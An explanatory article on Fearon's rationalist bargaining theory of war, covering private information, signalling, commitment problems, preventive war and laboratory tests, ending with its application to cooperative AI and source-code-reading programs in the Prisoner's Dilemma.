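# Fearon's puzzle: why rational actors fight costly wars

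## Why a bargain better than war exists, and how private information blocks it

The bargaining model of war is a theory in international relations that treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, such as a stretch of territory, and each can either accept a division of it or fight for the whole. Fighting destroys lives and property on both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division a war would produce. The theory is meant to explain why they sometimes fail to. Thomas Schelling described conflicts as bargaining in the 1960s, but the standard form of the model comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), it has since displaced the older view, in which a state goes to war because it wants something and victory is worth the losses. Scholars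 now also apply the model to civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism, and Allan Dafoe and other researchers on cooperative AI have applied it to conflicts involving AI systems.

### The puzzle

Fearon asked why wars recur even though they are costly. He set aside two common explanations. One is that leaders are irrational, and bias leads them to neglect the costs of war or misjudge the consequences of their actions. The other is that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs. He doubted neither explanation, and thought the domestic mechanisms very important in practice. But he argued that nobody can tell how much irrationality or bad domestic politics contributes to war without first knowing what would happen between rational states that each act as a single person. Working out that case might even strengthen the explanations based on irrationality, if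 some supposedly rational cause of war turned out to depend on faulty reasoning.

Fearon argued that a war needs explaining even when leaders wanted it. Many historians would disagree, because the leaders in plenty of wars saw a gamble worth the likely losses. Each side may well expect to gain from a war before it starts, but once it is over, both would have been better off with the same outcome and no fighting. Leaders know this in advance, so the question is what stops them from making that deal before they fight.

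### The bargaining range

A line from 0 to 1 represents the stake, and *x* is the share that goes to state A, with 1 − *x* for state B. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount *c*A and B an amount *c*B, in the same units as the stake. These costs are relative to the stake, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs even if a war would do modest damage. A's expected payoff from war is *p* − *c*A, and B's is 1 − *p* − *c*B.

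A therefore prefers any share above *p* − *c*A to fighting, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*B. These two points are the sides' reservation levels, the worst settlements they would accept rather than fight. The bargaining range lies between them, and its width, *c*A + *c*B, equals what the two sides together would lose by fighting. The two war payoffs add up to 1 − *c*A − *c*B, while a peaceful division adds up to 1, so peace always leaves a surplus to share, however lopsided the balance of power. If A becomes stronger, the range shifts in A's favour but does not close.

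In Fearon's illustration, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so neither should accept less than that. But any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting.

The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is one true probability that A would win, and both sides know it exists, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, the leaders do not prefer risk, so they like a certain half of the stake at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Dislike of risk only widens the range, because a settlement avoids the gamble of war. A leader who loved risk would resemble a compulsive gambler, and Fearon could suggest only Hitler as a possible case. Third, the stake is divisible, so that some feasible settlement falls inside the range.

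Two familiar explanations of war fail against this argument. Kenneth Waltz had written that among states "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it", since no world government exists to punish the use of force. That explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose to when both would lose less by settling. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had argued that war is rational when each side expects its benefits to exceed its costs. Even when both sides expect this, there is still a settlement that each prefers to war. In the $100 example, both players expect a profit of $30 from fighting, yet both should prefer to split the money.

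### Why rational rivals would disagree about their odds

The two sides may not see the range of bargains they both prefer to war if they disagree about who would win. Suppose each player in the $100 example is sure of winning. Each then values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both players $80. This kind of disagreement arises whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning sum to more than one. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with it.

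Fearon argued that rational leaders can disagree like this only when they have private information, meaning that one side knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not. He excluded overconfidence caused by national feeling because it is a bias. He also excluded the possibility that two general staffs might study the same facts and reach different forecasts because war is complicated. Under the strict definition of rationality he took from the game theorist John Harsanyi, two fully rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event must hold the same beliefs about it. Some scholars reject this demanding definition. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, for example, have built a model in which states hold different theories of how forces turn into victories, and "agree to disagree".

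Private information explains less about war than it first seems to, because a rational leader knows that the other side has secrets too and should distrust any estimate made without them. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) uses a dice game to show how far this distrust can go. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens. A naive Alice plays on a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob reasons the same way, so his willingness to play means that he has at least a 4, and her own 4 can no longer win. She should therefore play only on a 5 or 6. Bob also rules out playing on a 4, so a 5 can no longer win either. Two sixes would only tie and cost both players the fee, so neither ever plays. By this argument, two states that each treat the other's readiness to fight as evidence of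 strength would not go to war.

Fearon argued that if the two sides pooled what they know, they would reach a common estimate and could see the bargaining range. Both would gain from doing this, so ignorance alone cannot explain a war. The explanation must also include whatever stops them from telling each other the truth.

### Why a rational state takes the risk

States can fight even when they agree completely on their odds of winning, because they may still be uncertain about each other's resolve, the willingness to bear the costs of war for what is at stake. Fearon showed this with a game in which A makes a single demand and B either accepts it or fights. If A knew B's costs, it would demand *p* + *c*B, which B would be just willing to accept, and there would be no war.

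Now let A know only the range in which B's cost lies. Take *p* = 0.5 and *c*A = 0.1, and let *c*B be any number between 0 and 0.4 with equal likelihood. B fights when its cost is smaller than *x* − 0.5, so the chance of war after a demand of *x* is (*x* − 0.5)/0.4. War gives A 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and acceptance gives it *x*. A's expected payoff is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's expected payoff |
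|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.250 | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

A can safely demand 0.50, because every possible B accepts it. A does better by demanding 0.65 and accepting a three-in-eight risk of war. Each increase in the demand gives A slightly more if B accepts but makes war slightly more likely, and at 0.65 the two effects balance. When war happens, it leaves both sides worse off than a settlement could have. A B with a cost of 0.05 would have accepted any settlement that gave A less than 0.55, and A would have accepted any that gave it more than 0.4. They fight because A could not tell this B from one that would have conceded 0.65.

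Fey and Ramsay object that war in games of this type results from the rules. A learns from B's refusal that B is tougher than A had hoped, and would now like to make a better offer, but the game is over. Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that A might well remain optimistic after a refusal. The example above supports this. If B refuses 0.65, A learns that B's cost is below 0.15. If A then unexpectedly got another chance, it would demand 0.525, which still carries a one-in-six risk of war. A would make the safe demand only after a second refusal.

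Slantchev and Tarar also challenge the dice game's assumption that either player can call off the contest. Between states, this would mean that one side could impose peace on an opponent that prefers war to the terms. They analyse a game in which the side making the offers can always prolong the talks, and find that war never happens and the terms never change, however dissatisfied the other side is. The dissatisfied side can't carry out its threat to fight, so the other side has no need to offer it better terms. This seems the better of the two arguments, because peace needs both sides' consent, and a state that can refuse terms can also turn a rival's gamble into a war.

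Gartzke (1999) makes a different criticism in *War Is in the Error Term*. He accepts the logic but argues that it explains less than it appears to. A's demand already reflects everything A knows about B, so neither A nor a scholar with no better information can tell beforehand whether the demand will lead to war. In the game above, war occurs if B's cost is below 0.15, which A cannot observe. The same uncertainty and temptation to bluff are present in the five cases out of eight that end peacefully, so these conditions are necessary for wars of this kind but not sufficient. Gartzke compared explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

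His proof put the probability of war at 50 percent, a mistake that *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected. The original calculation based A's demand on the average opponent and ignored A's own cost of war, which would give a demand of 0.70 in the present example. If B's cost is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *C*, the correct probability is 1/2 − *c*A/2*C*. Doubling A's cost to 0.2 lowers the risk of war from 0.375 to 0.25. At a cost of 0.4, A makes only the safe demand.

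Costs therefore shift the odds of war in a predictable direction. This partly answers the criticism, and Fearon had expected something like it. He granted that secrets and reasons to lie are constant features of world politics, but said that a clear mechanism lets researchers ask which variables make it end in war. The correction did little to help those researchers because, as Coletta and Gartzke point out, no one can measure a state's costs of war well enough to know how often the model implies war for a given set of crises. Gartzke was also right that the theory cannot predict whether a particular crisis will end in war. An observer who knew everything A knew could do no better than put the chance of war at three in eight. Lake and Wan now list this unpredictability as a corollary of the theory.

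### Cheap talk and costly signals

To test whether A could simply ask B what it would fight for, Fearon let B make any announcement it likes before A moves. The announcement is cheap talk, a statement that does not itself affect either side's payoff, whether true or false. Suppose that A decided to demand 0.55 from a B that claims it would fight over anything more, and 0.65 from any other. Then a B with a cost of 0.3, which would in fact have conceded 0.65, makes the same claim as a B with a cost of 0.05. Every B says whatever brings the smallest demand, so A learns nothing and goes back to demanding 0.65. Fearon proved that in every equilibrium in which A does not choose its demand at random, A demands the same whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

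Fearon's proof covers a single encounter. He allowed that words could count for more if the same states met often enough in similar disputes to care about a reputation for honesty. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes another exception. A threat changes how other states see the threatening state's intentions, and they may respond in ways that hurt it. A state that makes a threat despite this danger reveals that it cares about the issue, even if the threat was private and the words themselves did the state no direct harm. The same danger can lead a resolved state to keep quiet, and Trager finds that this silence can lead to war. Private diplomacy can therefore reveal more than it does in Fearon's game, but only where a threat has consequences beyond the immediate demand.

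Otherwise B needs a costly signal, an action that convinces rivals because a weaker or less resolved side would not want to take it. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that voters would punish a leader for abandoning. Such actions are most convincing when they might actually start a war, because an irresolute state fears war more than a resolute one does. A rational state may therefore raise the risk of war on purpose to prove that it would fight if it had to. Mobilising troops and staking reputations also make it harder for either side to back down later.

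In July 1914 Germany secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and needed to know whether Russia and Britain would fight. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight, because Russia would have said the same thing if it meant to back down. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written on 18 July that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". On 26 July the German ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg feared that Britain and France would commit themselves to Russia in the belief that Germany was bluffing, and answer with a bluff of their own.

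Bethmann also hid Germany's full support for Austria. If it came out, Germany would look like the aggressor, and he risked losing both the Social Democrats at home and public opinion in Britain. So he avoided asking London directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. Fearon suggests this may be why the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, did not see the need for a sharper warning until 29 July. By then, military and diplomatic steps had made it harder for both Austria and Germany to back down.

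The documents fit the theory closely. Governments made clear statements that others had sound reasons to disbelieve, and proof came only through dangerous acts. But the documents do not establish that misinformation was the main cause of the war. One school of historians holds that Germany wanted the war, and Fearon himself thought that German fear of Russia's growing power, a problem of commitment rather than information, had made Germany more willing to risk it.

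War itself can be the signal. A state may fight over something minor so that other rivals don't conclude it is unwilling to fight. This is one explanation of the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam. Fearon interprets losing wars by small nations in the same way. In his view, the Finns and the Chechens fought much larger opponents to show how hard they would be to subdue.

### Hidden strength

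States sometimes hide their strength, which bluffing by weak states does not explain. Japan did this before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought a Russian victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. It offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria through 1903, but the Tsar, confident of his strength, made no real concession. Japan could not correct his estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Fearon offered the second reason as a plausible conjecture whose logic no one had yet worked out.

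Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, explains why states don't always prove their strength to avoid war, starting with a case in which disclosure was easy. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a much larger Confederate army surrounded the Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, would not accept the Confederates' claims about their size without proof, so a Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns. Wilder surrendered, and no battle followed. If proving strength can be this easy, strong states should do it all the time, and wars caused by misjudging an opponent's strength should be rare.

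Lindsey's answer is that an opponent who knows your plans also fights better. In an invented example, a state would win with probability 0.6 if its enemy guarded the wrong place and 0.3 if it guarded the right one, and war costs each side 0.05. If the state reveals its plan, war is worth 0.25 to it, and splitting the savings from peace equally would give it a settlement worth 0.30. If it keeps the plan secret and the enemy guesses right half the time, war is worth 0.40. It will therefore stay silent and fight unless the enemy offers at least 0.40 without knowing why. Weak states also have a motive to keep their enemies guessing. In 1943 the Allies had no realistic plan to invade Greece, but by pretending to have one they drew German troops away from Sicily. In this setting, war can begin because a state overrates its enemy and so spreads its defences against attacks that were never coming.

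Fearon himself pointed out a gap in the evidence. If hidden military strength were a major cause of wars, leaders in a crisis should lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when a rival stands firm. He knew of no clear case of a leader doing this, though leaders often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. He concluded that disagreements about strength might come less from private information than from bounded rationality, the limited ability of analysts to work through a complex question. This is a large concession, because the strictly rational account then no longer covers many of the wars Blainey attributed to such disagreements and must rely mostly on uncertainty about resolve.

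Lindsey's model offers one way to resist it. When surprise matters, both weak and strong states fight, so a rival's willingness to fight does not prove that it is strong and gives leaders much less reason to revise their estimates of the odds. A simpler possibility is that leaders enter a crisis with a fair idea of the other side's forces but a poor idea of its will, and so have more to learn about its will. This follows from *Informing the Leader* (Schub 2022), a study of how bureaucracies supply leaders with information in crises, which treats an adversary's political attributes as harder to assess than its military ones. Either explanation would account for what is missing from the records, but so would Fearon's suspicion that the staffs had the same facts and interpreted them differently.

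## Why rivals cannot rely on a bargain both prefer

Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses these figures to argue that private information cannot be the whole explanation for war, since after a few years of fighting each side usually has a fair idea of the other's strength and resolve. Britain's decision to fight in 1939 is also hard to explain by private information. In the games described so far, a state that knew exactly what its rival would settle for would always concede it, however large the concession. But after Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, Britain became surer of his aims and less willing to satisfy them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way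 of accommodating him".

Fearon's second explanation is the commitment problem, in which both sides know each other's strength, costs and aims, and both can see settlements they prefer to war. They fight because one of them would later gain by breaking any such settlement, and nobody can force it to keep its word. This makes Waltz's claim about anarchy, the lack of a world government, more precise. Anarchy causes war only where a state has both a reason and an opportunity to go back on the deal. Fearon described three such situations.

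### The advantage of striking first

Two gunslingers may both prefer living in peace to fighting a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Players who meet repeatedly can often keep each other honest by punishing a betrayal in the next round, but a gunslinger who is killed can't punish his killer.

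States are in the same position if attacking gives them much better odds than defending. Let *p*f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and let *p*s be its chance if B attacks first. A will respect a settlement only if its share *x* is above *p*f − *c*A, and B will respect it only if *x* is below *p*s + *c*B. No share meets both conditions if *p*f − *p*s exceeds *c*A + *c*B.

If *p*f = 0.7, *p*s = 0.4 and each side's costs are 0.1, A will attack unless it gets at least 0.6, and B will attack unless A gets 0.5 or less. If A would win with probability 0.55 when both attacked at once, that war would be worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B, so both would prefer a settlement that gave A 0.55 and B 0.45. But A could get 0.6 by breaking this settlement with a surprise attack, and B could get 0.5 by doing the same. The bargaining range still exists, but no settlement in it is stable.

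Only an improvement in the attacker's odds can close the range of stable settlements. If attacking just takes fewer lives and resources than defending, the range narrows but does not close. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, the range may even widen, because states that care most about survival have more to fear from any war.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Europe's leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had been at peace with the same military technology. They began to worry about losing the first strike only late in the July crisis, and attacking first also had political disadvantages. He thought such advantages more plausibly make other causes of war worse by leaving fewer stable settlements. With *p*f = 0.6 and *p*s = 0.5, for example, A's share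 must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, which is half the range the costs of war alone would allow. A few costly signals can then push the two sides past the point where they could still agree. Fearon believed this happened in 1914, and that the same signals might have done less damage if leaders had thought defenders had the advantage.

### Preventive war

Fearon considered preventive war more common and more important. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". The usual explanation, that a declining state attacks now because its rival may attack later, leaves out bargaining. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer the declining state concessions, now and in the future. A full explanation must also show why these offers fail.

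Fearon extended his game to an unlimited number of periods. In each period, A demands a share of the stake, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake in every later period. Both sides value a gain in the next period at a fraction δ of the same gain now. A's chance of winning a war is *p*1 in the first period, then rises to *p*2 and stays there.

With δ = 0.9, holding the whole stake forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. Suppose A's chance of winning a war rises from *p*1 = 0.3 in the first period to *p*2 = 0.7 from the second period on, and war costs each side 2. Once A is stronger, war is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to B, so B will accept a share as small as 0.1 in each period. A therefore demands 0.9 in the second period and every period after it. In general, A demands *p*2 + *c*B(1 − δ), where *c*B is B's cost of war.

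B can foresee this in the first period. If it fights at once, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it does not fight, the most A can offer is the whole stake for one period, worth 1, and a share of 0.1 in each later period, worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 today. The total of 1.9 is less than 5, so B attacks.

Fighting gives A 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 and gives B 5, so both would prefer any fixed share for A between 0.1 and 0.5 to war. For example, if A took 0.3 in every period, A would get 3 and B would get 7. But A cannot commit to keep taking 0.3 when it could demand 0.9.

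The general condition comes from comparing B's two choices. B attacks if

(1 − *p*1)/(1 − δ) − *c*B > 1 + δ(1 − *x*2)/(1 − δ),

where *x*2 is A's demand from the second period on. Replacing *x*2 with *p*2 + *c*B(1 − δ) and simplifying gives

δ*p*2 − *p*1 > *c*B(1 − δ)².

In the example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.02. The table shows what happens if A's chance of winning rises by less.

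| A's later chance of winning | B's payoff from fighting now | The most B can get by giving way | Outcome | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace | 5 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 3.70 | War | 1 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 1.90 | War | 1 |

B fights because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it expects an attack. In the later periods, A can get nearly everything by asking, so it has no need to attack. Fearon's example was the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States. But it would have controlled enough oil to drive a hard bargain with a country that relied on oil, whatever Saddam Hussein's intentions were.

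B also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting a worse share, A would not demand more after growing stronger, and B would have no reason to attack in the first period. But the threat is not credible, because in the second period B would do no worse by giving way than by fighting.

The table also shows that a rising state can gain by limiting its own growth. If A's chance of winning rises only to 0.35, A must leave B almost the whole stake in the first period, but it gets 0.55 in every later period. The total is worth 5 to A, compared with 1 if it grows faster and provokes a war. Fearon interpreted the old European practice of "compensation" in this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make similar gains, and sometimes did. This works only if a state can reliably limit or transfer the sources of its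 power.

Before 1914, German leaders feared that as Russia's army grew, Russia would pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed it, because a stronger Russia could push further and Austria would have to tolerate it. Fearon did not think that this fear alone produced the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, but they did not know whether it would. Both this uncertainty and Russia's inability to commit to restraint contributed to the war.

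### Strategic territory

The stake can be a source of power. A state that gives up a mountain pass loses the land and becomes less able to defend the rest. It might be willing to make one concession to avoid a war, but not if that concession allows the other side to demand more.

In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and he had just done something similar in the Baltic states. The Winter War followed, although both sides had clearly wanted to avoid it. Fearon suggested that Stalin's inability to credibly promise restraint may have caused or contributed to the war. The evidence does not separate this explanation from others, since Fearon also thought that private information had complicated the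 talks and used the Finns as an example of a small nation fighting for its reputation.

Fearon later worked out this case formally, and Powell describes the result. If each small piece of land changes the odds of victory only slightly, there is no war. The stronger side takes the territory piece by piece, and each demand leaves the other side just willing to give way. War requires a sudden jump in the odds, such as might follow the loss of a river line or a ridge. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump is enough if the two sides are sufficiently patient. Powell traces this to the assumption that war has a fixed cost, which becomes negligible beside a stake that lasts for ever. If war instead destroys a fraction *d* of the stake's value, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*). For a war that destroys a fifth of the value, the chance of victory must change by at least 25 percentage points.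 Few pieces of territory can shift the odds that much, and the Finnish islands probably did not.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Some disputed goods, such as a throne, cannot be divided. If every possible settlement gives everything to one side, there may be none that both sides prefer to war. Fearon accepted this logic but found the explanation less convincing than the other two. Most disputes involve several issues, so the side that gives way on one can receive money or a concession on another. The parties can also take turns or draw lots. He thought that when leaders treat an issue as indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself.

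Powell argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. Suppose A would win a war over an indivisible territory with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. Drawing lots with the same odds would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Both sides should therefore prefer the draw, because war is also a lottery but destroys part of what they are fighting over.

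Whoever loses the draw gets nothing by accepting the result, but can get something by fighting: 0.48 for A or 0.32 for B. Neither can commit to accepting a loss, so the draw cannot settle the dispute. Powell compares this to a contract dispute. Both parties would save money by going to an arbitrator instead of a court, but only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling and sue anyway.

Powell's argument implies that two states with an indivisible dispute need a way to hold the loser to the result of a lottery more than they need a cleverer way to divide the stake. But it assumes that they care only about who ends up with the stake. Some scholars believe that disputes over sacred places are especially hard to settle because believers see these places as indivisible. People who think it sacrilege to draw lots for a shrine would not value the lottery by their odds of winning, and for them Powell's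 alternative to war, which avoids its destruction, might not exist.

People may also respect the result of a coin flip that nobody enforces. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) describes an experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues in which two players could settle a dispute by flipping a coin, but either could reject the result and start a costly contest. Being able to flip a coin still reduced conflict in some cases. In an earlier experiment by Kimbrough and Sheremeta, side payments reduced conflict only when they were binding. Whether a deal needs enforcement therefore seems to depend on the kind of deal, at least when the stakes are small.

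### Large and rapid shifts in power

After reducing Fearon's three explanations to two, Powell argues that the different commitment problems share one cause. In each, two sides are dividing something that yields benefits over time, and neither can commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to secure an expected share, but fighting destroys part of what they are dividing. War becomes unavoidable if the amount one side can secure by force grows too much too quickly.

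In the preventive war example, suppose A's chance of winning rises to 0.8. From the second period on, A can secure 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 by fighting, so it would never accept less. That leaves at most 4 for B, worth 3.6 today. Even if B also gets the whole stake in the first period, its total is 4.6, which is less than the 5 it could get by attacking. Bargaining cannot prevent this war, because A cannot credibly promise B more than that total.

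Let *M*A and *M*B be the amounts that the two sides can secure by fighting now, *M*A′ the amount that A can secure in the next period, and *V* the value of the whole stake. B is certain to fight if

δ*M*A′ − *M*A > *V* − (*M*A + *M*B).

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side measures what the rivals save by not fighting. If the shift is larger than the savings, peace is impossible.

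This condition is stricter than Fearon's. With *p*2 = 0.7, the shift is 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 and the savings are 10 − 6 = 4, so Powell's condition does not hold, although Fearon's game ends in war. The two conditions differ because A makes all the demands in Fearon's game and so takes all the savings from peace in later periods. If B made the offers, it could keep half the stake after A's rise and would have no reason to attack. War is certain under any bargaining rules only if *p*2 is above about 0.76. Between 0.36 and 0.76, whether war occurs depends on how the two sides would share the later savings from peace. A moderate shift in power is therefore less dangerous than Fearon's formula suggests if the declining side can expect to keep some bargaining power.

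Powell applies the same reasoning to first strikes and territory. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which changes what each can secure by force. Giving up a strategic ridge has a similar effect. In both cases, the danger of war depends on how large the sudden shift is relative to the cost of fighting.

A shift in power inside a country can have the same effect. Suppose the ruling faction keeps 80 percent of what the state has and must leave 20 percent to the opposition. Its chance of staying in power is 50 percent if there is peace and 90 percent if the state wins a war. The state would win with probability 0.7, and war would destroy a tenth of the stake. The ruling faction would then reject any settlement that gave the state less than about 93 percent of the stake, while the other state would concede at most 73 percent. War would lower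 the country's expected share, but victory would make the faction more likely to stay in power. The opposition would gain by promising the rulers a larger share in return for peace, but the rulers could not trust it to keep that promise after taking power.

Powell adds a different cause of war, the cost of deterrence. Most models include the cost of fighting but treat the forces that deter an attack as free. If a state must spend heavily on its army every year to deter a rival, it may prefer to fight one war to try to end the threat for good.

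### Laboratory tests

Fearon's condition is hard to test on real wars because historians can seldom measure how much leaders care about the future. An experimenter can set this value through the probability that a game continues. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had students play the preventive war game for money, with a stake of 1 in each period, war costs of 0.2 and a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. After each period, the game continued with probability 0.3 in one treatment and 0.7 in the other, with 36 students in each. By Fearon's formula, the first treatment should never produce a war in the opening period and the second always should.

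The students played the experiment twice. In the first run, the rate of war was almost the same in both treatments. In the second, B rejected 63 percent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it was not. The gap was wider for generous offers of at least 0.7, of which B rejected 61 percent in the long game and 35 percent in the short one. This difference is in the direction Fearon's model implies and goes against the common view that a long future encourages cooperation. But the rates are far from the predicted 100 percent and zero. One reason for the many wars in the short game is that A offered too little, an average of 0.56 in the first run and 0.63 in the second, when an offer of 0.73 should have kept the peace.

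Abbink and colleagues tested the commitment problem more directly, with a two-stage game. A rising player offers a division of one unit in each stage, and a declining player accepts or fights for both units. The rising player cannot start a war, so the declining player has no reason to fear an attack. If the declining player would win an early war with probability 0.8 at a cost of 0.2, fighting is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. The rising player can offer at most 1 in the first stage and will offer nothing in the second, so the declining player should fight.

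Players fought fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller or when the rising player could bind itself to its second offer. Both results support Fearon's explanation, though the differences were much smaller than his theory implies. When fighting was very costly and the rising player offered as much as possible at the start, players almost never fought. Letting them exchange non-binding messages also reduced the number of wars.

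Wars also became rarer when the same two people played the game repeatedly. Each pair went through the whole shift in power again and again, and could build a reputation for fairness. In Tingley's game, power shifts only once, and a longer future means more periods under the worse terms that follow, so the two results are compatible. States rarely have the chance to build a reputation through repeated shifts, so Tingley's version is closer to the situation Fearon described.

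*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) tested both the commitment problem and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict, but adding private information to a game with shifting power made no significant difference. This suggests that once a declining side has a strong reason to attack, uncertainty about its opponent does little to make conflict more likely. The result does not rule out an effect of private information where power is stable.

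Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, tested whether conflict depends on if the sum at stake is growing, constant or shrinking. Over 21 periods, one player's relative strength rose from 0.2 to 0.8 while the other's fell by the same amount. In each period they shared the sum equally unless one of them paid to challenge the division, which reduced the sum and split it according to strength. Conflict was most common when the sum shrank over time and least common when it grew, although players who cared only about money would have challenged in the same periods in all three treatments. The declining player challenged less often than predicted in every treatment, but the difference was significant only with a growing sum. The experiment cannot show why bargains fail, since players could not offer each other a different division, but it shows that the same shift in power can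 lead to more or less fighting depending on whether people expect the stake to grow.

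## Conflict between AI systems, and between AI systems and people

Fearon wrote about states, but his argument needs only two parties that want the same thing, can harm each other and have no authority above them. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues used the argument to help define cooperative AI, a field that studies how people, machines and organisations with different goals can improve their joint welfare. They distinguish this field from AI alignment, which tries to make a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Two negotiating programs could each serve their owners faithfully and still end up in a costly conflict, because the owners want the same thing.

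### What cooperation requires

Dafoe and colleagues group the abilities that agents need to cooperate by the failures they prevent. Understanding (predicting what others will do and knowing what they want) and communication address failures of information. Cooperation can also fail when nobody lacks information, so they add commitment as a third ability, citing Fearon and Powell. They discuss indivisible stakes only in a footnote, where they follow Powell in tracing the problem to commitment. Institutions, from driving conventions to constitutions, support all three abilities. Fearon has since conjectured that designing institutions is the harder and more important part of the problem.

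The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how commitment can help. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. Sharing information can't help, because the players already know everything about the game. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help either, since the other player would defect and get 1.5. But it is enough for one player to commit to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so both cooperate.

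A commitment device can add a penalty for breaking a promise or remove options altogether, as when an invading army burns its boats. An agent can make a unilateral commitment alone, while a multilateral one, such as a contract, needs the consent of everyone involved. Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because they may require only one action that is hard to reverse, as when a large firm adopts a technical standard and others follow. Dafoe and colleagues think unilateral conditional commitments are much harder to construct, because the agent must bind itself to a pattern of behaviour instead of a single act. Several conditional commitments can together serve the same purpose as a contract. For example, some American states have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same.

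### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs might make conditional commitments more easily than people or states do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code. If both players submit the same program, and it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both cooperate and neither would gain by submitting a different one. But this program also defects against a program that differs by one character, even if that program would have cooperated.

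Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version avoids this. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs would simulate each other in a chain, but each level has a probability ε of ending it. With ε = 0.05, the chain ends after 20 levels on average, and both programs cooperate.

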